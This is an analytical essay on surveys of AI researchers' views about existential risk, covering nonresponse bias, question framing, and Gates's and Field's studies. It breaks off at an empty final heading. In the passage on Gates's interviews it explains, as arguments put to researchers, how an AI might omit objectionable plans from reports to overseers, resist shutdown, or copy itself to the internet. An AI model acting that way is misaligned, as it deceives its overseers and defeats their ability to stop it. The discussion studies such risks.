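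AI Impacts has a convincing answer to the complaint that few respondents answered the extinction question. In 2023 it gave each respondent one of three versions, and only about a quarter saw the one about extinction within 100 years. A reader who noticed only that version could easily conclude that the other respondents had skipped the question. In total, 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, and 97% answered the separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

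Splitting the sample makes each result slightly less precise. With 660 answers, a figure of 40% has a margin of error of about four points, compared with about three for the 1,321 people who answered the general version. The complaint is stronger for the 2022 survey, where a question that went to a quarter of the 738 respondents would have had about 185 answers and a margin of about seven points.

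Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey. To check how much the missing answers could matter, AI Impacts assumes that the people who dropped out were the least concerned in the sample, and that those who skipped the question were the least concerned of the rest. The true median would then be at what now appears as the 45th percentile. It would still be 5%, because so many people gave that answer.

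Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in January 2024, objected to how the questions framed the subject and brought up the influence of effective altruism. The order of the questions gives the framing objection some support. The extinction question, which had three versions, came at the end. By then, some respondents had considered an argument that AI could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. People who have just spent several minutes on such possibilities may find catastrophe easier to imagine than a colleague asked in casual conversation would.

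AI Impacts points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any about extinction. It also ran several versions of its questions and published the differences. Readers can therefore see how particular phrases affected the answers, but not how taking a survey about the future of AI affected them, because every respondent took one.

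Grace also responds to the suspicion that AI Impacts arranged its results to please funders. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find and that the project spent around $100,000 on payments meant to reduce bias. This makes deliberate distortion implausible, but it is weaker evidence against bias from honest choices by people who take the danger seriously, such as combining extinction with disempowerment in one question.

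### How much could uneven response matter?

The complaint that is harder to answer concerns the 85% who did not reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers do not seem worried about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently than those who replied.

The possible damage is easy to calculate. Suppose that 40% of respondents are concerned, and that concerned people are *r* times as likely to respond as the others. The true share of concerned researchers is then

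0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*r*)

The table shows what this means when the overall response rate is 15%.

| *r* | True share concerned | Response rate of the concerned | Response rate of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |

In the row for *r* = 2, a group of 100 researchers would include 25 who are concerned. Six of those 25 reply (24%), as do nine of the other 75 (12%). The survey therefore has 15 respondents, and reports that 40% of them are concerned.

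The formula does not include the overall response rate, so a survey with a low rate is accurate if *r* is 1, and a high rate does not guarantee accuracy. AI Impacts notes that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. A 2003 analysis found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This answers the criticism that AI Impacts recruited poorly, but *r* is still unknown.

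A low response rate widens the possible range for the share of all invited people who are concerned. If 15% respond and 40% of those respondents are concerned, 6% of the people invited are known to be concerned and 9% are known not to be. The true share is 6% if none of the remaining 85% are concerned and 91% if all of them are. With a 60% response rate and the same 40% of respondents concerned, the limits would be 24% and 64%. For the 2024 edition, with a 10% response rate and 51% of respondents concerned, the limits are about 5% and 95%.

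Both extremes are implausible, but even the lower limit implies some gap between private and public views, if signatures are the measure of public concern. In 2023 about 2,640 people answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and at least 38% of them, or about 1,000 researchers, gave a chance of 10% or more. That is more than the "hundreds" who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Nonresponse bias affects the size of the gap, but some gap would remain even if every researcher who ignored the survey were unconcerned.

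### Which groups replied more

Grace and colleagues compared respondents with people who had not replied, using public information, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. AI Impacts singles out two exceptions:

- Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.
- People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia responded at about 84% of the overall rate, and their median estimates of extinction or disempowerment were higher.

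Neither difference suggests that the survey greatly exaggerates concern. Women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their share of the sample fell short by just three or four points. If women were 20 points less likely than men to be concerned, correcting the shortfall would lower the overall figure by less than one point. Correcting for people who had studied in Asia would raise it.

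For comparison, men were about 1.6 times as likely to respond as women. If researchers concerned about AI were likewise 1.6 times as likely to respond as others, the 40% would fall to about 30%. There is no particular reason to expect the two effects to be equal, but the comparison shows that values of *r* around 1.5 are ordinary, while 3 would require a much stronger effect than any AI Impacts singles out among demographic groups.

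Demographic checks cannot measure *r*, because two men with the same age, university and citation count can disagree about AI. AI Impacts therefore looks for signs that people's opinions influenced whether they took part.

AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, since some know of the survey and a few have written in to make sure their colleagues received an invitation. But few respondents can be safety researchers, because almost all safety researchers would presumably say they have thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% of respondents said so. Even if everyone in that 10.3% was concerned, removing them would lower the share of concerned respondents from 40% to 33%. That correction is too large, because safety researchers belong to the field and some of them should be in the sample.

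Sceptics may also have declined to answer. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions, or roughly 490 people in 2023, left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 490 left because they found the subject silly, counting them as unconcerned would reduce the 40% to 34%.

Other sceptics may never have opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Twelve did, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research, such as attention moving from "systemic problems" to long-term risks, or advocacy for slowing AI down. From this tiny poll, Grace guesses that opinion might account for about 10% of nonrespondents, though she thinks even that unlikely. If all of these people are unconcerned, and opinion didn't affect whether anyone else responded, the 40% figure would fall to about 37%.

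The three corrections overlap, but they can be applied together. Removing every respondent who had thought a great deal about the subject, adding back the 490 who left, and assuming that 10% of nonrespondents stayed away on principle gives a true share of about 25%, the same as with *r* = 2. So even at their most damaging, the known sources of bias would leave about a quarter of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable.

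The calculation doesn't account for researchers who didn't respond because they weren't interested. The invitation left out the topic of risk, but it did say the survey was about the future of AI. That may appeal to researchers who expect AI to transform the world, while those who see it as one engineering tool among others may delete the email. People who expect dramatic progress may also be more likely to expect disaster, in which case the survey would have overrepresented concerned researchers despite the vague invitation.

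### Two tests for selection by opinion

AI Impacts looked at whether its name might attract worried researchers. In 2022 Grace sent small batches of invitations under different logos and affiliations, including Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about extinction. Some invitations had no logo. The combinations of logos all drew response rates of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace stresses that this was not a careful experiment, since she was trying to find the most effective invitation and changed other things along the way.

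Equal response rates would also not prove that the same kinds of people replied. A well-known safety organisation's logo might attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones, leaving the total unchanged. Comparing the risk estimates of people who saw different logos would be more informative, though the small batches might contain too few answers for a reliable comparison.

The 2016 results are some evidence that familiarity with AI Impacts did not skew the later surveys. AI Impacts was almost unknown then and its response rate was somewhat higher, but the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the median was also at least 5% among researchers who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia, and among those in industry or academia, although AI Impacts is presumably better known in some of these groups than in others.

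To argue that worried volunteers did not produce its headline figure, AI Impacts relies most on respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as the headline figure. Fear is unlikely to have led people who had barely considered the danger to take the survey.

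This is good evidence only about the median of 5%, which is hard to shift because many respondents answered exactly 5%. It does not show that the share of respondents above 10%, or the mean of 16.2%, would be as stable. The test removes worried volunteers, but it cannot restore sceptics who never replied, such as critics who have read a great deal about AI risk and consider it nonsense. They would be missing from both the full sample and the selected group.

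If respondents who can hardly remember discussing the subject give the same median as everyone else, some of them probably made up a number on the spot. Stronger evidence that the sample is unbiased therefore also means that the result depends more on people whose opinions may have been unformed.

Grace suggests measuring nonresponse bias more directly by paying some people much more than $50. AI Impacts could offer $500 to a few hundred randomly chosen researchers on its list. If half of them replied and 40% of those were concerned, the same share as in the main survey, it would be hard to argue that the usual respondents are unusually worried. If the share fell to 25%, concerned researchers would have to be about twice as likely as others to answer the ordinary survey, even if the better-paid group were representative. A cheaper check would compare people who answered the first email with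 those who needed several reminders, assuming that reluctant respondents are more like people who never reply.

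## Two surveys that asked different questions, in 2016 and 2026

Even a survey with a perfect sample can mislead if someone presents the results as answers to a question that respondents never saw. Oren Etzioni in 2016 and a team at University College London (UCL) in 2026 each published a survey as evidence that few AI researchers fear a catastrophe. Neither survey asked respondents how likely a catastrophe was.

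### The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question poll to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. AAAI fellows have usually made important contributions to the field for at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the poll gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) answered anonymously.

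| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September, Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows saw no foreseeable threat.

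Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell was worried about the danger, but he had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's reasoning counted him as unworried. It would also have counted Bostrom as unworried, though his book on the dangers of superintelligence had provoked Etzioni's article, because Bostrom thought that experts' typical forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the same logic would justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

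Their objection is decisive because all 60 fellows who expected superintelligence could have feared it, or none of them could have, and the poll results would have been the same. Even the 20 who answered "never" might have feared a disaster caused by less capable AI. The AI Impacts survey from the same year shows that people can expect advanced AI to be far off and still be concerned about it. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2061, 45 years away, yet the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%.

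Dafoe and Russell offered Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as better evidence. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This question did concern danger, but the 15% combines two very different outcomes. A researcher who gave 14% to a bad outcome and 1% to a catastrophe would count toward that majority. AI Impacts cites the reply under another title, "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", which is a stronger claim than this figure can support.

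A question about the effects of human-level machines also presupposes that someone will build them. A researcher might see a 1% chance that anyone ever does, and a 15% chance that the effects would be bad if someone did. That researcher would count as worried in Bostrom's survey despite putting the overall risk at only 0.15%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, made a similar complaint to Scientific American about AI Impacts' 2023 survey. For some of its questions, respondents were told to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task.

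Etzioni replied in November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, as his article had done. He did not explain how a question about dates could show what the fellows thought about danger.

### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey that asked researchers directly about their worries. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the paper-sharing website arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a random 99,516 of them and sent two reminders, but offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations,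 and the rest in industry or government.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, whereas AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The figures differ because they are based on different groups of respondents. Of those emailed, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% finished it and consented to take part. All three rates are well below the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Both surveys could have nonresponse bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect some in theirs.

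They report that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the breakdown: 54% saw more benefits, 33% saw benefits and risks as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. The same answers could be reported as 42% of researchers thinking the risks are at least as large as the benefits.

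Someone who expects small risks and small benefits can also give the same answer to a question about their balance as someone who expects both to be enormous. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

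The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It received 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, mentioned existential risk.

That result became more prominent over time. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), came with a list of 13 main findings that did not mention existential risk. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, later wrote an article about the written answers, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The 2026 paper includes the figure in its abstract, and its authors treat it as a corrective to the attention extinction receives in the media and policy.

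Karanam adds that the share was about the same in academia and industry. This is weak evidence that industry researchers have no special worry to hide, because 3.4% of the respondents outside universities and research organisations would be only about 30 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### What the 3% measures

People can worry a great deal about something without worrying about it most. The UCL survey also let respondents choose as many possible harms as they liked from a list. According to Tech Brew, 77% chose misinformation, but only 8.8% of the written answers named it as the greatest worry. Similarly, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent, while 4.0% of the written answers mentioned privacy. Someone who saw only the written answers might wrongly conclude that more than 90% of researchers were unconcerned about misinformation.

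Misinformation's share was about 9 times as high on the list as in the written answers, and privacy's was about 16 times as high. If the same ratios held for existential risk, its 3.4% share of written answers would correspond to 30% to 55% of researchers choosing it from a list. The ratio for existential risk could be different, so these figures aren't estimates, but they show that the 3.4% is compatible with widespread concern.

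The figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. An answer could fall into several categories, so the combined share is between 4% and 12%. The upper figure is generous, because the disempowerment category includes a loss of meaning due to automation, and one answer under "advanced AI" only calls AGI "the most interesting one". Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk.

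The team did combine categories for worries about how people use AI, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. This is about seven times the share for existential risk alone, but might be only about twice the share for all five categories related to advanced AI.

There is still a good argument that the low figure partly reflects how seriously researchers take the danger. If half of them really believed that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction or something comparable, more than one in 30 would probably name it as their greatest worry. Even among respondents who thought AGI was inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment.

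However, how much people worry about a harm depends on more than its size and probability. They tend to worry about things that are already happening or that they can influence. Someone who sees a 10% chance of nuclear war this century may worry more about their rent. Likewise, a researcher who reviews papers full of invented references may think first of misinformation.

A small survey from October 2026 suggests that researchers can give both kinds of answer. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, 28.2% named economic and political effects, and a smaller share named AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. More than 40% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century, so at least 12% of respondents must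 have given that estimate while naming something other than misaligned AI as the main danger. Some of them may have been thinking of a catastrophe caused by people, since malicious use included biological weapons. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, too, many more respondents were seriously concerned about misinformation than about powerful AI with badly set goals. The two surveys therefore conflict much less on similar questions.

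### Do probability questions assume special knowledge?

O’Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, so they did not ask for any. In their view, AI Impacts treated researchers "as possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future. They argue that asking researchers to predict extinction reveals little about how varied or uncertain their opinions are, and prevents them from describing risk in their own terms. They also cite research on other technologies suggesting that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed.

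Part of this objection is that researchers can't know the probability of extinction, and hardly anyone in the dispute claims they can. Grace and colleagues write that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz notes that published forecasts differ enormously and concludes that we can't learn much about the world from such predictions.

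But even an inaccurate forecast can be good evidence of what the forecaster thinks. Dafoe and Russell recount that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's remark is useless as a guide to nuclear power, but a historian would still quote it to show what leading physicists were saying in 1933.

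Grace defends AI Impacts' questions in a similar way, writing that people have often claimed or assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and that even uncertain guesses are enough to disprove this. Karanam likewise says the UCL survey is valuable for what it shows about researchers' perceptions of risk, not for its power to predict. If that justifies asking researchers what worries them, it also justifies asking how likely they think extinction is. The UCL team itself asked respondents for a prediction, though not a percentage, when it asked whether AGI was inevitable. About 51% agreed that it was.

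The defence assumes that respondents' numbers reported beliefs they held, but some respondents may not have had a belief to report. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane. One researcher may answer 10% after thinking through several ways people could lose control of AI. Another may mean only that nobody knows and that a disaster can't be ruled out. Neither researcher is confident that AI is safe, but only the first answer supports a headline that researchers put the risk at one in ten. If many respondents resemble the second researcher, it is less surprising that so few name extinction as their greatest worry.

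Percentages show how much researchers differ from one another if the results include more than the median, but they don't show how unsure each person is. A survey could let people answer that too little is known to make an estimate, as some of the experts questioned by Svenska Dagbladet did, according to Omni. It could also ask people how confident they are in their estimate, as the Harvard event survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did, using a scale that started at "pure guess".

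### How much of the gap could come from the questions

The two surveys led to similar headlines by different routes.

| | AAAI fellows, 2016 | UCL survey, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When will we achieve superintelligence? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
| Possible answers | Three periods of time, or never | Anything respondents wrote, which the team sorted into 51 categories |
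| Result | 92.5% answered "more than 25 years" or "never" | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Headline | Experts don't see superintelligent AI as a threat | "Our survey suggests not", on whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat |
| Worried person who would seem unworried | Someone who expects dangerous AI in 30 years | Someone who fears extinction, but fears misinformation more |

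The UCL survey is much more informative about concern than Etzioni's poll. Unlike the poll, it shows that most researchers don't think of extinction first when asked about their worries.

The effect of the question is clearest in two surveys from 2024. That summer, 3.4% of UCL's respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. In December, 51% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Both surveys were private, so differences between what people say in private and in public cannot explain the gap of almost 48 points.

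Some of the difference may come from the samples. The UCL team's list included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, while AI Impacts invited authors from six leading AI venues. Concerned researchers may also have been more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. If they were twice as likely to respond as others, the true figure would be 34% instead of 51%. Counting all five of the UCL categories related to advanced AI, assuming no overlap, would raise the UCL figure to 12%. The remaining difference of 22 points is probably mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

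An apparent private-public gap of 20 points or more could therefore arise without anyone hiding anything. Suppose 40 members of a department of 100 see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only four consider it their greatest worry about AI. A journalist who asks all 100 what worries them most will hear about catastrophe from four, while a confidential survey that asks for probabilities will find 40 who put the chance at 10% or more. Readers might suspect that 36 people kept quiet out of fear, although all 100 answered both questions honestly.

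The choice of question can reverse the direction of the gap. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate and make the field look more preoccupied with extinction than it is. People who cite AI Impacts often argue that researchers are more worried than their public silence suggests. Fewer than 5% of the researchers on AI Impacts' 2023 list signed that year's statement on extinction, which seems very low compared with 51% but not with 3.4%.

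In the UCL survey, only 3% to 12% of researchers raised existential risk or related worries when they answered an open question privately. If a similarly small share raise them in interviews and lectures, fear of speaking out need not be the reason. This comparison does not explain researchers who give a high probability of catastrophe in private but deny any serious risk when someone asks them directly in public.

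To measure the gap properly, a survey would have to ask researchers in private the same question they have answered in public. The Harvard event survey did something close to this when it quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and asked its audience how strongly they agreed. Asking a representative sample of AI researchers the same thing in confidence would show how many privately agree with the statement that the signatories endorsed publicly.

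## Interviews and the 2025 survey on what researchers know about the risk arguments

Many of the researchers who answered these surveys may have had no view until they read the question, and so no private view to conceal. Two projects give some indication of how common such researchers are. In 2022, Vael Gates talked researchers through the arguments for catastrophic risk and recorded their reactions. A later survey by Severin Field, published in 2025, asked researchers which of the basic ideas they knew.

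### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and early March 2022, about nine months before the release of ChatGPT. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five were outside recommendations, mostly senior researchers whose opinions on safety seemed especially worth hearing.

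In a talk that June, Gates (2022) explained that the first email had left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample, though it did include an example interview question about the largest benefits and risks of AI. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people contacted replied, despite an offer of payment, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people with time to talk.

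Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. It began with broad questions about AI and about the world in 50 years' time, which most interviewees had not thought about. Gates then asked when, if ever, AI would be general enough to do the job of a company's chief executive, and used this imaginary executive to introduce two arguments:

1. *The alignment problem.* The owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a formula that a machine can optimise. A highly intelligent system will therefore fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous.
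2. *Instrumental incentives.* The AI's plans fail whenever someone shuts it down. If people must approve its plans on the basis of a one-page memo, it will do better by leaving out whatever they would object to. It therefore has an incentive to prevent people from stopping it, even though nobody gave it a drive to survive.

Interviewees commented on each argument, and Gates often argued back. For example, when people said that humans could physically stop a dangerous system, Gates answered that a system as intelligent as a human might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. The interviews were meant to explore opinions through discussion, so a polite interviewee may have agreed more readily than they would have on a form.

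An assistant read the transcripts and tagged what people said with labels such as "valid" or "invalid". The interviewer occasionally corrected a tag, but nobody checked them all. Anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, whatever else they said.

### Agreement on first hearing

About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, a term that can also refer to making today's systems reliable. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and Gates noted that some of them might not have been able to define it. Very few people knew the details of the two arguments.

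One reader of Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which contains 11 of the conversations, thought instead that many researchers knew the arguments well and that many had read at least part of Bostrom's book on superintelligence. Gates replied that the 11 included the five recommended researchers, who had thought about alignment far more than most. In the larger sample, most people had not heard of alignment or thought much about the distant future.

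Fifty-five of the 97 people called the alignment argument valid at some point, including 30 who had not heard of AI alignment before. Roughly half of those new to the term accepted the argument, compared with a little over 60% of those who knew it.

Many interviewees gave more than one answer. Fifty-eight called the alignment argument invalid at some point, and only 95 responded to it, so at least 18 people called it both valid and invalid within the hour. At least 15 did the same with the argument about incentives. Some may have held a consistent but qualified view, since the "invalid" tag covered replies such as saying that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Others were probably making up their minds as they spoke. Similarly, nine of the 30 people who said at some point that such general AI would never exist also estimated when it would.

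Of the 58 people who answered a question about whether they had changed their minds on anything during the interview, 24 said they had. The interviewer tended to skip this question with people who seemed unmoved, but even if none of the other 39 interviewees changed their minds, the 24 would be about a quarter of the total. Five to six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The email did not repeat the original questions, so it is unknown whether anyone would have given the same answers again.

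### Field's survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Most of the people on the list had published papers at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

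Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
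| Instrumental convergence: very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: aiming AI at what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression: a basic statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization: training a model to make as few errors as possible on its data | 43% | 26% |
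| Markov random fields: a way to model how many variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence is the general idea behind the second argument that Gates presented. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% more knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

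The familiarity ratings probably overstate how many people had never come across the ideas, because people can know an idea without knowing its technical name. More than 40% of respondents barely knew the term "empirical risk minimization", though most people who train models do it routinely. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, far more than the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

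### What respondents agreed with

Field then asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, taken from objections researchers had raised in Gates's interviews. In these statements, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

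| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
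| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Two of these groups are very small. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% worked on safety and 8.1% did something else. These percentages exactly match a total of 86 people, split 57, 14, 8 and 7, rather than 111. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey. Every average in the safety column is a whole number of sevenths, and every average in the industry column is a whole number of fourteenths, which suggests that only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry rated the statements. If one safety researcher had switched from one end of the scale to the other, the group's average would have moved by more than half a point.

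The seven safety researchers have little effect on the overall percentages. Even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, leaving them out would lower overall agreement only from 77% to about 75%. The margin of error from chance alone is about nine points. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Separating the groups does not correct for this bias within each group.

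Field describes the 77% as a consensus, but the statement is about what researchers ought to do, not how great the danger is. Someone could agree with it because they think engineers should always consider the worst case. If the same people rated every statement, many apparent sceptics must have agreed with it too. At least 20% of respondents would have said both that researchers should be concerned and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and at least 19% both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to worry about. People can hold either pair of views consistently, for example if they worry about catastrophes caused by less advanced AI. But some may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, as people without a settled view often do.

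The 42% figure is better evidence on the question that Etzioni did not ask in his 2016 poll. Field asked directly whether AGI was too far away to worry about, and most respondents disagreed or were neutral.

### Two clusters of belief

Some answers tended to go together. Respondents with what Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" perspective believed that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They usually wanted AGI sooner. Respondents with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective believed that drives for self-preservation will emerge and that researchers should be concerned. They generally knew more of the safety concepts.

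Field based the clusters on pairs of answers with a correlation of at least 0.25. These correlations show which beliefs tend to occur together, but not that respondents divide into two camps. Most of the academics' averages are near 3, which could mean that they were split or that many were undecided.

The clusters are evidence against the most extreme version of the unformed-opinion explanation, because random answers would not have produced them. However, a general feeling about AI could have produced them. Someone who likes the technology may dismiss catastrophic risk and expect an off switch to work without having considered either question.

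Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is thin. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Safety researchers may explain part of this difference. If 20 respondents knew the idea, three of them agreed. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was too low. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13, or 23%, agreed. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, rather than reading making them worry.

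An experiment within the survey tested this more directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but chance could explain the change. If respondents had been sceptical only because they didn't know the arguments, or had been inventing their answers, a vivid warning might have changed their ratings more. But each passage had only about 20 readers, and people who have just rated a statement tend to repeat their rating. Gates's interviewees may have changed their minds more often because they spent most of an hour with someone who answered their objections.

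### How a missing opinion becomes a gap

Suppose a researcher who works on image compression has never considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and so has never mentioned it to colleagues. When a survey asks her for a percentage, she remembers a headline, decides that 0% would be too confident and 50% far too high, and answers 10%. The analyst records a private estimate of 10% and no public statement. The record would be the same for a colleague who also answered 10% but had worried for years and was afraid to say so.

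A researcher with no view on the risk can answer an open question, like the one whose answers Karanam sorted, by writing about something else. If the question requires a percentage, she has to give a number anyway, and many of the answers behind the medians of 5% and 10% in AI Impacts' surveys may be numbers of this kind.

In Gates's interviews, 57% of interviewees accepted the alignment argument, but more than half of those who accepted it had not heard of AI alignment before the interview. Some may have known the idea under another name, but the rest could not have been hiding their agreement beforehand. Comparing the 57% with the much smaller share of researchers who had made the argument publicly could therefore greatly overstate how many were keeping quiet.

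Other researchers may have a vague attitude rather than a settled view. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that most people in machine learning have an implicit sense that things will turn out fine by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence, even though they aren't confident that AGI will go well or is far off. Someone with this attitude might put the risk at 5% in a survey without feeling worried or seeing any reason to tell anyone.

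### Why the arguments might be unfamiliar

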